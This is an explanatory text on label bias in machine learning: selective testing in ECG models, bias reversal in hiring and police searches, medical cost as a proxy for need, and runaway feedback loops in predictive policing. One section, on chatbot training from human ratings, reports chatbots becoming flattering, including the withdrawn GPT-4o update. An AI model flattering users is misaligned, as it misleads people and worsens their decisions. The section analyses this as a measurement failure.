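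Schubert and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with illness that doesn't show on an ECG. Suppose 10% of people with a normal-looking tracing have such an illness. Doctors notice other signs, such as severe chest pain or a worrying blood result, so they test 90% of the people who have the hidden illness and 10% of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, as with the hospital's missing patients, the odds of hidden illness among the tested are the odds in the population times the ratio of these two rates. This is 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, so half of the tested people have the illness. Among the untested, the odds are 1/9 × 0.1/0.9 = 1/81, so about 1% have it.

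If the rate among tested people were equally high for every kind of tracing, the ranking wouldn't reverse. But doctors also test people because of their tracings. Suppose another 1,000 people have worrying tracings. The hidden illness is just as common among them, and 300 more have an illness that does show on the ECG. Doctors test 90% of this group, whatever their symptoms.

| | Normal-looking tracing | Worrying tracing |
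|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill people | 100 (10%) | 400 (40%) |
| Tested | 180 | 900 |
| Ill people among the tested | 90 (50%) | 360 (40%) |
| Untested | 820 | 100 |
| Ill people among the untested | 10 (1%) | 40 (40%) |

A model trained on the tested people will correctly learn that, among them, those with normal tracings are more often ill, but the opposite is true for everyone else. Testing is a collider because both the tracing and the other symptoms affect who is tested, so restricting the data to tested people links a normal tracing to hidden illness.

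Schubert and colleagues simulated this effect at different strengths. They calculated the risks exactly, so training errors couldn't explain the result. When 70% of the illness was hidden and doctors tested people at random, the scores ranked untested people reasonably well. As doctors targeted their tests more closely, the AUC eventually fell below 0.5 and reached 0.38. With fully targeted testing, it dropped below 0.5 once hidden illness made up about 35–40% of cases. Scores for visible illness alone stayed informative throughout.

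The version with 70% hidden illness is extreme, because about 45% of the simulated people are ill. The lower threshold is more realistic, since it requires only 10–12% of people to have the hidden illness. Neither figure is an estimate of how common hidden illness is in a real emergency department.

The simulation also tested an obvious repair, giving more weight to tested people who resemble the untested. Weights based on the ECG alone left the AUC at 0.38. Weights that also used the other symptoms behind doctors' decisions raised it to 0.64, but a file of tracings and diagnoses doesn't contain those symptoms. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything the decision-maker knew. For example, if doctors never test a certain kind of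 patient, there are no tested patients of that kind to give more weight to.

### Heart attacks and unstable angina

If hidden illness is the cause, models should do better when their label is an illness that shows on the ECG. Schubert and colleagues tested this with 17,016 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had their heart arteries examined. They trained a separate model for each diagnosis and then applied them to the US patients.

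Some heart attacks produce a characteristic ECG pattern called ST elevation. Unstable angina is a loss of blood flow without detectable damage to the heart muscle, and the ECG can be normal.

| Label used in training | AUC for that label in Chongqing | AUC for cardiac events, catheterised US patients | AUC for cardiac events, untested US patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
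| Heart attack with ST elevation | 0.908 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without ST elevation | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.517 |

The heart attack models still worked for untested patients, but the unstable angina model ranked them backwards. Of the untested patients in the lowest-scoring tenth for unstable angina, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% in the highest-scoring tenth. The model for any acute coronary syndrome combined the two patterns, so risk was high at both ends of its scale and its scores were nearly useless overall.

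The theory predicts this, but other explanations are possible. No Chongqing patient had both unstable angina and a heart attack, and nearly a quarter of those without unstable angina had a heart attack. A model could therefore identify unstable angina partly from the absence of heart attack signs on the ECG. People with high scores would then have fewer cardiac events, even without any hidden illness. This would also help explain why the model ranked catheterised patients backwards.

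The outcome for untested patients is imperfect too. Many people with an undetected blockage have no cardiac event within 30 days, and many events have other causes. A frail patient might have a very abnormal ECG and a high risk of dying but be a poor candidate for surgery on an artery. The scores also did no better than chance at predicting deaths and events confirmed by a troponin test, but these outcomes have the same weakness. The three models trained in the US were tested on a new population and a new outcome at the same time, so selection alone may not explain drops such as the one from 0.77 to 0.48.

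The study is therefore strong evidence that good results on tested patients can fail to hold for other patients, and weaker evidence that hidden illness is the main reason. Better evidence would come from catheterising some patients whom doctors would normally send home, though the procedure has risks.

An auditor who had only the catheterised patients' file would find genuine tracings and accurate labels. A cardiologist might be suspicious if people with normal tracings were ill more often than people with abnormal ones. But if the model predicts any acute coronary syndrome, its positive cases include both illness that shows on the tracing and illness that doesn't, which could make the pattern hard to spot.

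### Why a held-out test set has the same fault

If the held-out patients also come from the tested group, checking the model on them won't reveal the error. In the example with 2,000 tracings, the model estimates a 50% risk for tested people with normal tracings and 40% for those with worrying ones, and these estimates will match the rates in a large held-out set of tested people.

If the engineers recorded untested people as healthy, the test set penalises a better model for identifying ill people whom doctors overlooked, because each high risk score it gives them counts as a false alarm. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the underlying difficulty, which is that the data for judging a new system come from the same human decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

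The score can be too low or too high. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulated 10,000 patients and a model that predicted each patient's risk exactly. The model's true sensitivity was 75%, but it appeared to be 63% when outcomes were available mainly for borderline patients and 85% when they were available mainly for clear-cut ones. When availability depended on the outcome itself, measured sensitivity was correct, but the predicted probabilities no longer matched the recorded rates.

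Corbin and colleagues also simulated a model that advises doctors at Stanford not to order blood tests whose results are predictable. If doctors follow the advice, the hospital can check the model only against results that are hard to predict. The model's measured AUC was up to 20% lower than its real AUC, so a hospital might abandon a model that works. They propose withholding some of the alerts at random.

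### When a harsher decision-maker produces a kinder model

When engineers left out untested people, group B looked more ill than group A, although doctors had neglected group B. If a higher predicted risk leads to more care, a model trained on those data would favour group B. *Bias In, Bias Out?*, by the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth, calls this "bias reversal" and explains when it happens.

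Suppose that 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job with identical résumés. A manager interviews them all, but the interviews leave no record. The groups are equally good:

| Impression in the interview | Applicants in each group | Would do well in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 180 |
| Average | 300 | 180 |
| Weak | 500 | 100 |

The manager is prejudiced against group B. He hires strong and average applicants from group A but only strong ones from group B. What a model learns from his decisions depends on the label:

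| Label | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Did well in the job, among people hired | 72% | 90% |
| Was hired, among all applicants | 50% | 20% |
| Did well in the job, with rejected applicants counted as failures | 36% | 18% |
| Target: would do well in the job, among all applicants | 46% | 46% |

A model trained on the performance of the people he hired will prefer group B, because he demanded more of applicants from that group. The harsher he was toward them, the stronger the preference. A model trained to copy his hiring decisions will instead learn his prejudice against group B. So will a model trained on data that labels rejected applicants as failures, which is the same choice as recording untested patients as healthy.

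Rambachan and Roth prove this for police searches. In their model, officers search a white person if the chance of finding something illegal is at least c, and a Black person if it is at least c − τ, where τ measures the officers' prejudice. As τ grows, officers search more Black people who are carrying nothing illegal, so a smaller share of their searches of Black people succeed. An algorithm trained on the results will rate Black people as less risky. This resembles the New York stops, where officers stopped minority people for trivial reasons, which made police force against them look rarer.

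The result holds only if the decision-maker knows something that the data lack. If the manager had seen only the identical résumés, he could not have picked out the best people in group B. He must also judge both groups equally well and differ only in the standard he sets for each. Suppose he learns nothing from group B's interviews and hires 200 of its members at random. Then 46% of them will do well, compared with 72% of the people he hired from group A, and the model will learn a bias against group B. Rambachan and Roth mention that their conclusion might fail if there are stereotypes or unequal accuracy, though they show that it still holds under some kinds of random error in the decisions.

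The model must also have group membership as an input, or be able to infer it from other inputs. Otherwise, the effect can be in either direction. Finally, the recorded outcomes must be accurate. If supervisors underrate group B's work, or police plant evidence on Black people, the model learns that prejudice from the recorded outcomes.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theorem with more than 350,000 searches by New York police. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the algorithm, then deleted some of the searches to imitate different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice increased, the algorithm placed fewer Black people in the top half of predicted risk. With more prejudice, it placed more Black people there if it instead predicted who would be searched, or counted people who weren't searched as carrying nothing. Because the researchers built the prejudice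 into the data in the form their theory assumes, this confirms that the mechanism works with realistic inputs, but not that real officers behave that way.

A model that reverses a decision-maker's prejudice isn't necessarily more accurate. The hiring model overestimates group A by 26 percentage points and group B by 44, so the manager's prejudice has increased the model's learned bias. In the police example, prejudice reduces the error for Black people. If officers searched all of them, the algorithm would estimate their risk correctly and overestimate only the risk of white people. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) finds that whether a firm gains from a model that reverses a recruiter's bias depends on how much the recruiter discriminated.

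An auditor can't tell from these records whether the manager set a higher bar for group B. A higher bar could explain why he hired fewer people from that group and why they did better. But if group B had 200 strong applicants and 800 weak ones, an unprejudiced manager who hired every strong and average applicant from both groups would leave exactly the same records. In that case, only 34% of group B would do well in the job, and the model would be wrong to favor them.

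Some of the missing outcomes can be estimated if decision-makers differ in how strict they are. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* does this using the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City, and its corrected predictions were more accurate than conventional ones based only on released defendants. If a single manager made every hiring decision, the employer would have to hire some of the applicants that manager rejected to see how they performed.

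## Labels that measure something other than the intended outcome

Even if the employer hired every applicant and no outcomes were missing, the file would not show how well people did their jobs, because employers usually record a supervisor's rating instead. The rating is a proxy label, a recorded outcome that developers use in place of the one that matters. Developers also use diagnoses as a proxy for disease, arrests for crime, and medical bills for the need for care.

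### When a proxy label is biased

A proxy label is biased if, among people with the same true outcome, the recorded value differs by group. With Y for the true outcome, Y′ for the label and G for the group, an unbiased label satisfies

Y′ ⊥ G | Y

Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra help to the people who need the most care, and it trains a model to predict their medical costs. Care costs $1,000 per unit of need in group A but only $700 in group B, whose members see a doctor less often when they are ill:

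need for care → recorded cost ← group

The hospital admits everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit of need | $1,000 | $700 |
| Cost of a person with a need of 8 | $8,000 | $5,600 |
| Need at which a person is admitted | 8 | about 11.4 |

Suppose care for the same level of need costs 30% less in group B than in group A. Even if a model predicts every bill to the dollar, a program that admits people by predicted cost can turn away someone in group B with a need of 11 and admit someone in group A with a need of 8. Testing the model on held-out cost data would show no errors. An auditor who sees only the costs can't rule out that the same need costs the same to treat in both groups and that group B needs 30% less care.

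Random errors in the label do less damage. If clerks mistype bills equally often and in both directions for each group, the errors cancel out in a large sample. Such errors in a yes-or-no label don't cancel out, but people with the same true risk still get the same estimate, whatever their group. If clerks flip 10% of all labels at random, a true risk of 20% looks like 26% and a true risk of 10% looks like 18%.

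Researchers also use "proxy" for an input that stands in for something else about a person. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) gives the examples of insurance type, which can indicate socioeconomic status, and arrival by ambulance, which can indicate access to health care. Such an input can be accurate, and deleting it does not correct a biased label.

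The two kinds of proxy do interact. Suppose assessors add half a point to every man's application and take half a point off every woman's. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows how much of this reaches a model that predicts the assessors' scores:

added bias = 2b × (p_m − p_f)

Here b is the half point. The same application can present as male or as female, and p_m and p_f are the respective probabilities, given the model's inputs, that the applicant is a man. If these are 90% and 20%, the male version scores 0.7 points higher. If the inputs carry no information about gender, the added bias is zero. This fits Jones and Glocker's finding that mislabelling one group did more harm when a classifier could easily identify the group.

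### Medical costs as a measure of need

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. Tools of this kind assess about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

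The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

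The score predicted costs almost equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport and work, as well as distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

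Black patients cost more than white patients on average, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker, with 1.9 conditions against 1.2. An auditor who made the usual comparison between groups, looking only at the cost labels, might have wrongly concluded that the labels favoured Black patients. The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when the auditor compares equally ill patients, which requires a second measure of health and a record of race.

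To estimate how many Black patients were left out, the researchers simulated replacing the healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, so a new model would probably raise the share by less.

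They then trained three models that differed only in their label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
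| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was reasonably good at finding patients who scored high on the other two measures, so a developer could have defended any of these labels. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first label and the last.

Doctors' judgement had little effect on the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

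The best evidence that the label caused the problem came from the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, keeping the sample, inputs and training method the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

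*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes choosing between labels using a statistic based on how learnable each group's data are. Among high-risk patients, the statistic differed between Black and white people when the label was cost but not when it was chronic conditions. This method still requires someone to supply an alternative label to compare.

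### What a fairness test on the label implies

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same average outcome. Statisticians call this criterion sufficiency:

Y ⊥ G | score

The algorithm roughly passed the test for costs but failed it for chronic conditions. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, studied when the result of such a test on a proxy label is evidence about the true outcome.

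The answer depends partly on whether the label is an effect of the true outcome (a downstream label) or a cause of it (an upstream label). Cost is a downstream label for need. High blood pressure is an upstream label when a developer uses it in place of a later stroke, the outcome that matters.

By the definition above, a downstream label such as cost is unbiased if people with equal need have equal costs, whatever their group. For an upstream label such as blood pressure, the condition is reversed, so people with equal blood pressure should have an equal risk of stroke, whatever their group.

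| Label | What always follows | What follows only with further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream, unbiased | A model that fails on the label also fails on the true outcome | A model that passes on the label also passes on the true outcome |
| Downstream, biased | Nothing | A model that passes on the label fails on the true outcome |
| Upstream, unbiased | A model that passes on the label also passes on the true outcome | A model that fails on the label also fails on the true outcome |
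| Upstream, biased | Nothing | A model that passes on the label fails on the true outcome |

These results hold for a restricted set of causal diagrams, in which the inputs affect the later of the two variables only through the earlier one. For an unbiased downstream label, the reason is that

P(label | score, group) = Σ P(label | truth) × P(truth | score, group), summed over the possible true outcomes

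Only the last factor can differ between groups. If the labels differ at the same score, the true outcomes must differ as well.

Finding no gap between groups in the labels is evidence of no gap in actual illness only if the label is informative enough. Suppose that, among people with the same score, 40% of group A and 20% of group B are ill, and the label marks 60% of ill people and 40% of healthy people as ill. The label then marks 48% of group A and 44% of group B as ill. The true gap is 20 percentage points, but the gap in the labels is only 4, which a small study could easily miss. A label that marked ill and healthy people equally often would hide the gap entirely.

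For biased labels, the main additional assumption is that different effects do not happen to cancel each other out. Mhasawade and colleagues leave the exact conditions to future work, but in their simulations, models trained on a biased label passed the test on that label and failed it on the true outcome.

Adjusting a model to pass a fairness test on a biased label can make it less fair. Mhasawade and colleagues trained models to predict costs on a synthetic version of the hospital's data, treating the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased label. Without race as an input, the model failed the test on both labels. At the same score, white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race roughly equalised costs at each score but widened the gap in conditions.

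The $8,000 cut-off shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's inputs include each person's need but not their group, and the groups are equally large at every level of need. The model will predict $850 per unit of need for everyone and admit people from both groups at a need of about 9.4. It gives equally needy people the same score, yet it fails the test on costs, because people in group A cost more than people in group B with the same score. If group membership is added as an input, the model predicts costs perfectly, and the thresholds go back to 8 for group A and 11.4 for group B.

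To apply these criteria, an auditor has to know the causal diagram and have at least one unbiased label. Mhasawade and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can identify a biased label without an unbiased one to compare it with. If a dataset contains only costs, an auditor can run the fairness test but can't tell whether passing it indicates fairness.

### Several faults in one label

A label can have other problems besides measuring the wrong thing. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, put five of them in a single causal diagram. The care programme could have all five:

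| Fault | How it could arise in the care programme |
|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Cost differs systematically from need |
| Intervention effects | The programme improves patients' health, so their later records understate how much they needed it |
| Selective labels | Nobody observes how enrolled patients would have fared without the programme |
| Selection bias | Doctors enrolled some kinds of patient more often than others |
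| Confounding | Something doctors noticed but did not record affected both who enrolled and how they fared |

Measurement error can affect any label. The other four problems arise only when the decision can change the outcome, as enrolment can. They don't affect a model that counts the objects in a photograph, because its answer doesn't change what is in the picture.

Fixing one fault in a label can leave another. If the hospital replaces cost with later health as the label, patients whom the programme helped will look as if they never needed it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind on their health measures.

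A label can also fail to measure the intended outcome even when it is recorded correctly, as with the deaths in the pneumonia project. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) gives another example, skin cancer. Biopsies may detect the cancer reliably, but Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so a model of past diagnoses does not show what equally prompt testing would have found.

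Guerdan and colleagues recommend treating measurement and prediction as separate steps. Developers first choose a recorded variable to represent the outcome they care about, then train a model to predict that variable. Held-out data can test only the second step. One suggestion for the first step is to imagine an oracle that predicts the label perfectly and ask what concerns remain. For medical costs, the remaining concern is the difference between 8 and 11.4.

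Another suggestion is to train a model on one proxy and check it against others, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with their three labels. This is most useful when the proxies have different faults. Rearrest and conviction, for instance, both depend on where the police look, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either measures crime.

### How an extra input can make a model worse

American judges often use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial. They want to know who is likely to commit another crime, but developers train the scores on later arrests and convictions. Where someone lives affects the chance of arrest even if it has no effect on what they do. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite research on speeding tickets, which varied between neighbourhoods even after adjustment for actual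 speeding, as estimated from the movement of mobile phones. (Arrests can also steer later patrols, which is a separate problem.)

Developers commonly give a model all the information they have, on the theory that it will ignore whatever doesn't help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can fail with a biased label. In their example, past arrests are a collider:

policing in the neighbourhood → past arrests ← past offending

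Suppose two people have equally long arrest records, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. They are therefore less likely to offend again, but they may still be more likely to be arrested again. If so, a model trained to predict arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise their risk score, whereas a model of offending should lower it.

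The formulas in the supplement by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues make it possible to calculate the damage. Suppose every variable has a variance of 1, policing and offending each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and past and future offending have a correlation of 0.4. The neighbourhood has no effect on offending. The average squared errors are then:

| Inputs to a model trained on arrests | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting offending |
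|---|---|---|
| None (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding the neighbourhood makes the model much better at predicting arrests, but it also makes the model worse at predicting offending than one that gives everyone the same score.

The general result compares the errors of a larger and a smaller model in predicting the true outcome:

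error of larger model − error of smaller model = D − 2C

D is the amount by which the extra input reduces the error in predicting the label. C is the average covariance between the larger model's predictions and the true outcome, among people with the same values of the other inputs. In the example, D is 0.115 and C is about −0.024, so the error in predicting the true outcome rises by 0.162. D is positive whenever the extra input changes the predictions, so such an input always increases this error if C is zero or negative. In the simplest linear case, this happens when the input is correlated with the label but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction.

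The conventional advice is right if the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise. In that case, adding inputs does not increase the error in predicting the true outcome, at least when there is enough data to fit the model well.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used the felony arrests that Gaebler and colleagues had studied. They had real data on rearrests but had to simulate offending, because nobody observes it directly. Leaving out location helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, and hurt if they were sufficiently more likely to. An auditor can't tell which case applies, because the file shows how location relates to arrests but not how it relates to offending.

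Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic version of the health-cost data to check the result against a measure of health. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs and the other with only the 128 that described current health. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more people who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. A hospital that has only costs as a label may therefore do better by leaving out past spending and demographics, though it needs some knowledge of health to be confident of this.

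### A device that works less well on dark skin

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations for documenting medical data, points out that instruments can also produce biased records. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood from light passed through a finger, and skin pigment can affect the reading. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples from patients' arteries. When the device showed an apparently safe oxygen saturation of 92–96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients.

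An oximeter's errors differ between groups, so the same reading means different things for Black and white patients. If one patient in ten is Black and the model's inputs don't include race, it will estimate a 4.4% risk of dangerously low oxygen for everyone with such a reading. That estimate is a little too high for white patients and much too low for Black patients.

The model can learn to correct for the difference in oximeter error between groups if the label comes from blood samples and the other inputs reveal the patient's group. It can't if the label is itself an oximeter reading, because the input and the label then share the same error. An auditor with only the oximeter readings would see plausible numbers for everyone. The blood samples are much better evidence, but doctors take them mainly from patients they are worried about, so the exact percentages may not apply to other patients.

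### Human ratings of chatbot answers

Developers train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers. Typically, people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that this model rates highly. The label is what a person preferred, but the developers also want answers that are true and useful. Guerdan and colleagues count such ratings as proxy labels and note that they can vary with the raters, the context and the instructions.

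The definition of a biased label applies here if the groups are kinds of answer rather than kinds of people. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one flatters the user. If people rate the flattering answer higher, the label is biased in its favour, and training on it will make the chatbot more flattering.

There is good evidence that user ratings can fail to measure whether a chatbot's answers help people. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated those answers as higher in quality.

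In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that previously limited flattery. Trials with users before the release had gone well, which would be expected if they also measured what users liked. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode is weaker evidence about ratings than the experiments are.

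An auditor could see from the ratings that raters tend to prefer agreeable answers. Someone would have to check the answers against another standard, such as whether their factual claims are true, to learn whether the agreeable ones are better.

### If every label is a proxy

Nobody can observe need, job performance or the quality of an answer directly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls measurement bias inevitable. One might conclude that the objection to proxy labels applies to every model and is therefore no use for criticising any particular one.

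Some proxies are much worse than others for a given purpose. The gap between the label and the true outcome matters when it differs between groups by enough to change decisions. If care cost $980 per unit of need in group B instead of $700, the $8,000 cut-off would admit people from that group at a need of 8.2, and few patients would fall between the two groups' thresholds. If an insurer wants to forecast its spending, cost is the intended outcome, so there is no gap.

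Testing a label against the true outcome requires a measure of that outcome, which will be another proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues used chronic conditions to measure health, but people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. An imperfect measure can still be informative if we know which way it errs. If doctors miss more conditions in Black patients, the true difference in health at equal risk scores is even larger than the study found.

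A label can also pass the test for one pair of groups and fail it for another. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) re-examined the health-cost case with two simple models, one trained on costs and one on the number of conditions. Training on conditions narrowed the racial gap by about 0.47 conditions. The model trained on costs also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a comparison by race would not reveal. The model trained on conditions did not show this gap.

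## Decisions that shape the next dataset

Even a label that passes every test today may fail next year, because people act on a model's predictions and their actions affect the next batch of records. For example, police who patrol where a model predicts crime will find crime there, and the next version of the model will learn from what they found. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a model's outputs influence the data that later train it or its successor. (Models also produce text and images that end up in training data, but the loops below all run through decisions about people.)

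### What a decision can change

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and distinguished five types of feedback loop by what the decision changes.

| What the decision changes | Name of the loop | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes forward | Sampling | People with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Representation |
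| Whose outcome enters the data | ML model | A bank learns about repayment only from people it lends to | Representation |
| The recorded inputs | Feature | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Measurement |
| The outcome itself | Outcome | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | Measurement |
| People's characteristics | Individual | Recommended news articles change a reader's political opinions | Historical |

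The first two loops are versions of selection and selective labels, except that the model's own predictions now help determine who is missing from the data. The link between outcome loops and measurement bias is less convincing. When a borrower defaults because of a high interest rate, the label is correct, but it describes repayment at that rate, and the bank may want to know who would repay at an ordinary one.

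People may also change their behaviour to get a better decision. If a college publishes its admission rule, some applicants will become better prepared for college, while others will practise for the entrance test and improve only their scores. A file of test scores would not distinguish the two groups.

Feedback can make bias worse or correct it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends a video to 1,000 users in two groups, one of them less interested in the video on average. In one version, users who didn't get the recommendation left, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In another version, the two groups were equally interested, but the website at first underestimated one group's interest. Feedback removed this error because the website kept collecting accurate new information about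 what users liked.

Epidemiologists know a similar structure from patients who receive treatment repeatedly. For many years, doctors decided when to give HIV patients antiviral drugs partly by counting their CD4 cells, which are immune cells that the virus destroys. The drugs raise the count, and the new count affects the next decision:

treatment in January → CD4 count in June → treatment in June

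The June count also reflects how ill the patient is, so it confounds the effect of the June treatment. But it mediates the effect of the January treatment, which works partly by raising the count. An analyst who ignores the count gets the effect of the June treatment wrong, and one who compares only patients with equal June counts hides part of the benefit of the January treatment. Epidemiologists call this treatment-confounder feedback. James Robins developed methods that can handle this problem, but they require a record of each treatment and of the facts that doctors used to choose it.

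### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, imagine a police officer who visits one of two districts each day. They represent the crime records by an urn that contains a red ball for every recorded crime in district A and a black ball for every recorded crime in district B. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. Red sends the officer to A, and black sends the officer to B.
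2. The officer finds a crime with a fixed probability, such as 10%.
3. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the districts have equal crime rates, but past policing left 60 records from A and 40 from B. The officer has a 60% chance of going to A, so the next crime to enter the records also has a 60% chance of coming from A. The expected share of records from A is then

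0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60%

The same argument applies to every later crime, so the expected split stays at 60 to 40 forever. After 1,000 days, the average result is:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes on record at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Visits | 600 | 400 |
| New crimes found | 60 | 40 |
| New crimes per visit | 10% | 10% |

An auditor who has only the crime records will find that new crimes are split between the districts in the same way as old ones, which seems to confirm the old records. Crimes per visit would show that the districts are equal, but the auditor can't calculate that rate because the records leave out visits on which the officer found nothing.

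A single run of the process can drift away from 60%. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting counts. With 60 and 40 records, the share has about a 95% chance of settling between 50% and 70%. With only 6 and 4, the range is about 30% to 86%. More patrols don't pull the share towards the correct 50%, because each visit provides information about only one district.

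If the crime rates differ, the patrols gradually shift towards the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that with rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B eventually approaches 100%, although B has only slightly more than half the crime.

But "eventually" can be a very long time. Apart from chance variation, the number of balls for B grows in proportion to the number for A raised to the power 11/10. If A starts with 60 records and B with 40, B will catch up after about 65,000 visits, but it won't hold 90% of the records until there are more than a hundred trillion of them. The theorem is therefore a poor forecast for districts with such similar rates, and the original 60–40 split is the more realistic concern.

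The drift is faster when the rates differ more or old records lose their influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use, and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. The busier area should have received 57% of the patrols, but within 1,000 days it was getting nearly all of them.

Crimes that residents report can limit the drift, because they enter the records no matter where the officer goes. If reports and the officer's discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula implies that the busier Oakland area would get about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 57%. That error is much smaller, but the calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate.

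### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. Their method draws a second ball after each discovery and adds the new record only if the two balls have different colours. With the example's 60–40 split, this keeps 40% of the 60 new crimes found in A and 60% of the 40 found in B, leaving 24 from each district.

The correction works because, on any day,

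chance of a new record from A = share of A × crime rate in A × share of B

chance of a new record from B = share of B × crime rate in B × share of A

The shares appear in both lines, so they cancel out when we compare the districts, leaving only the crime rates. We can get the same result by keeping every record and dividing each district's count by its probability of a visit, which gives 60/0.6 = 100 for A and 40/0.4 = 100 for B. Survey statisticians use such weights when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

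The researchers also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial system that assumes each crime temporarily raises the risk of more crime nearby. In simulations with the Oakland data, its uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run. After the correction, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio.

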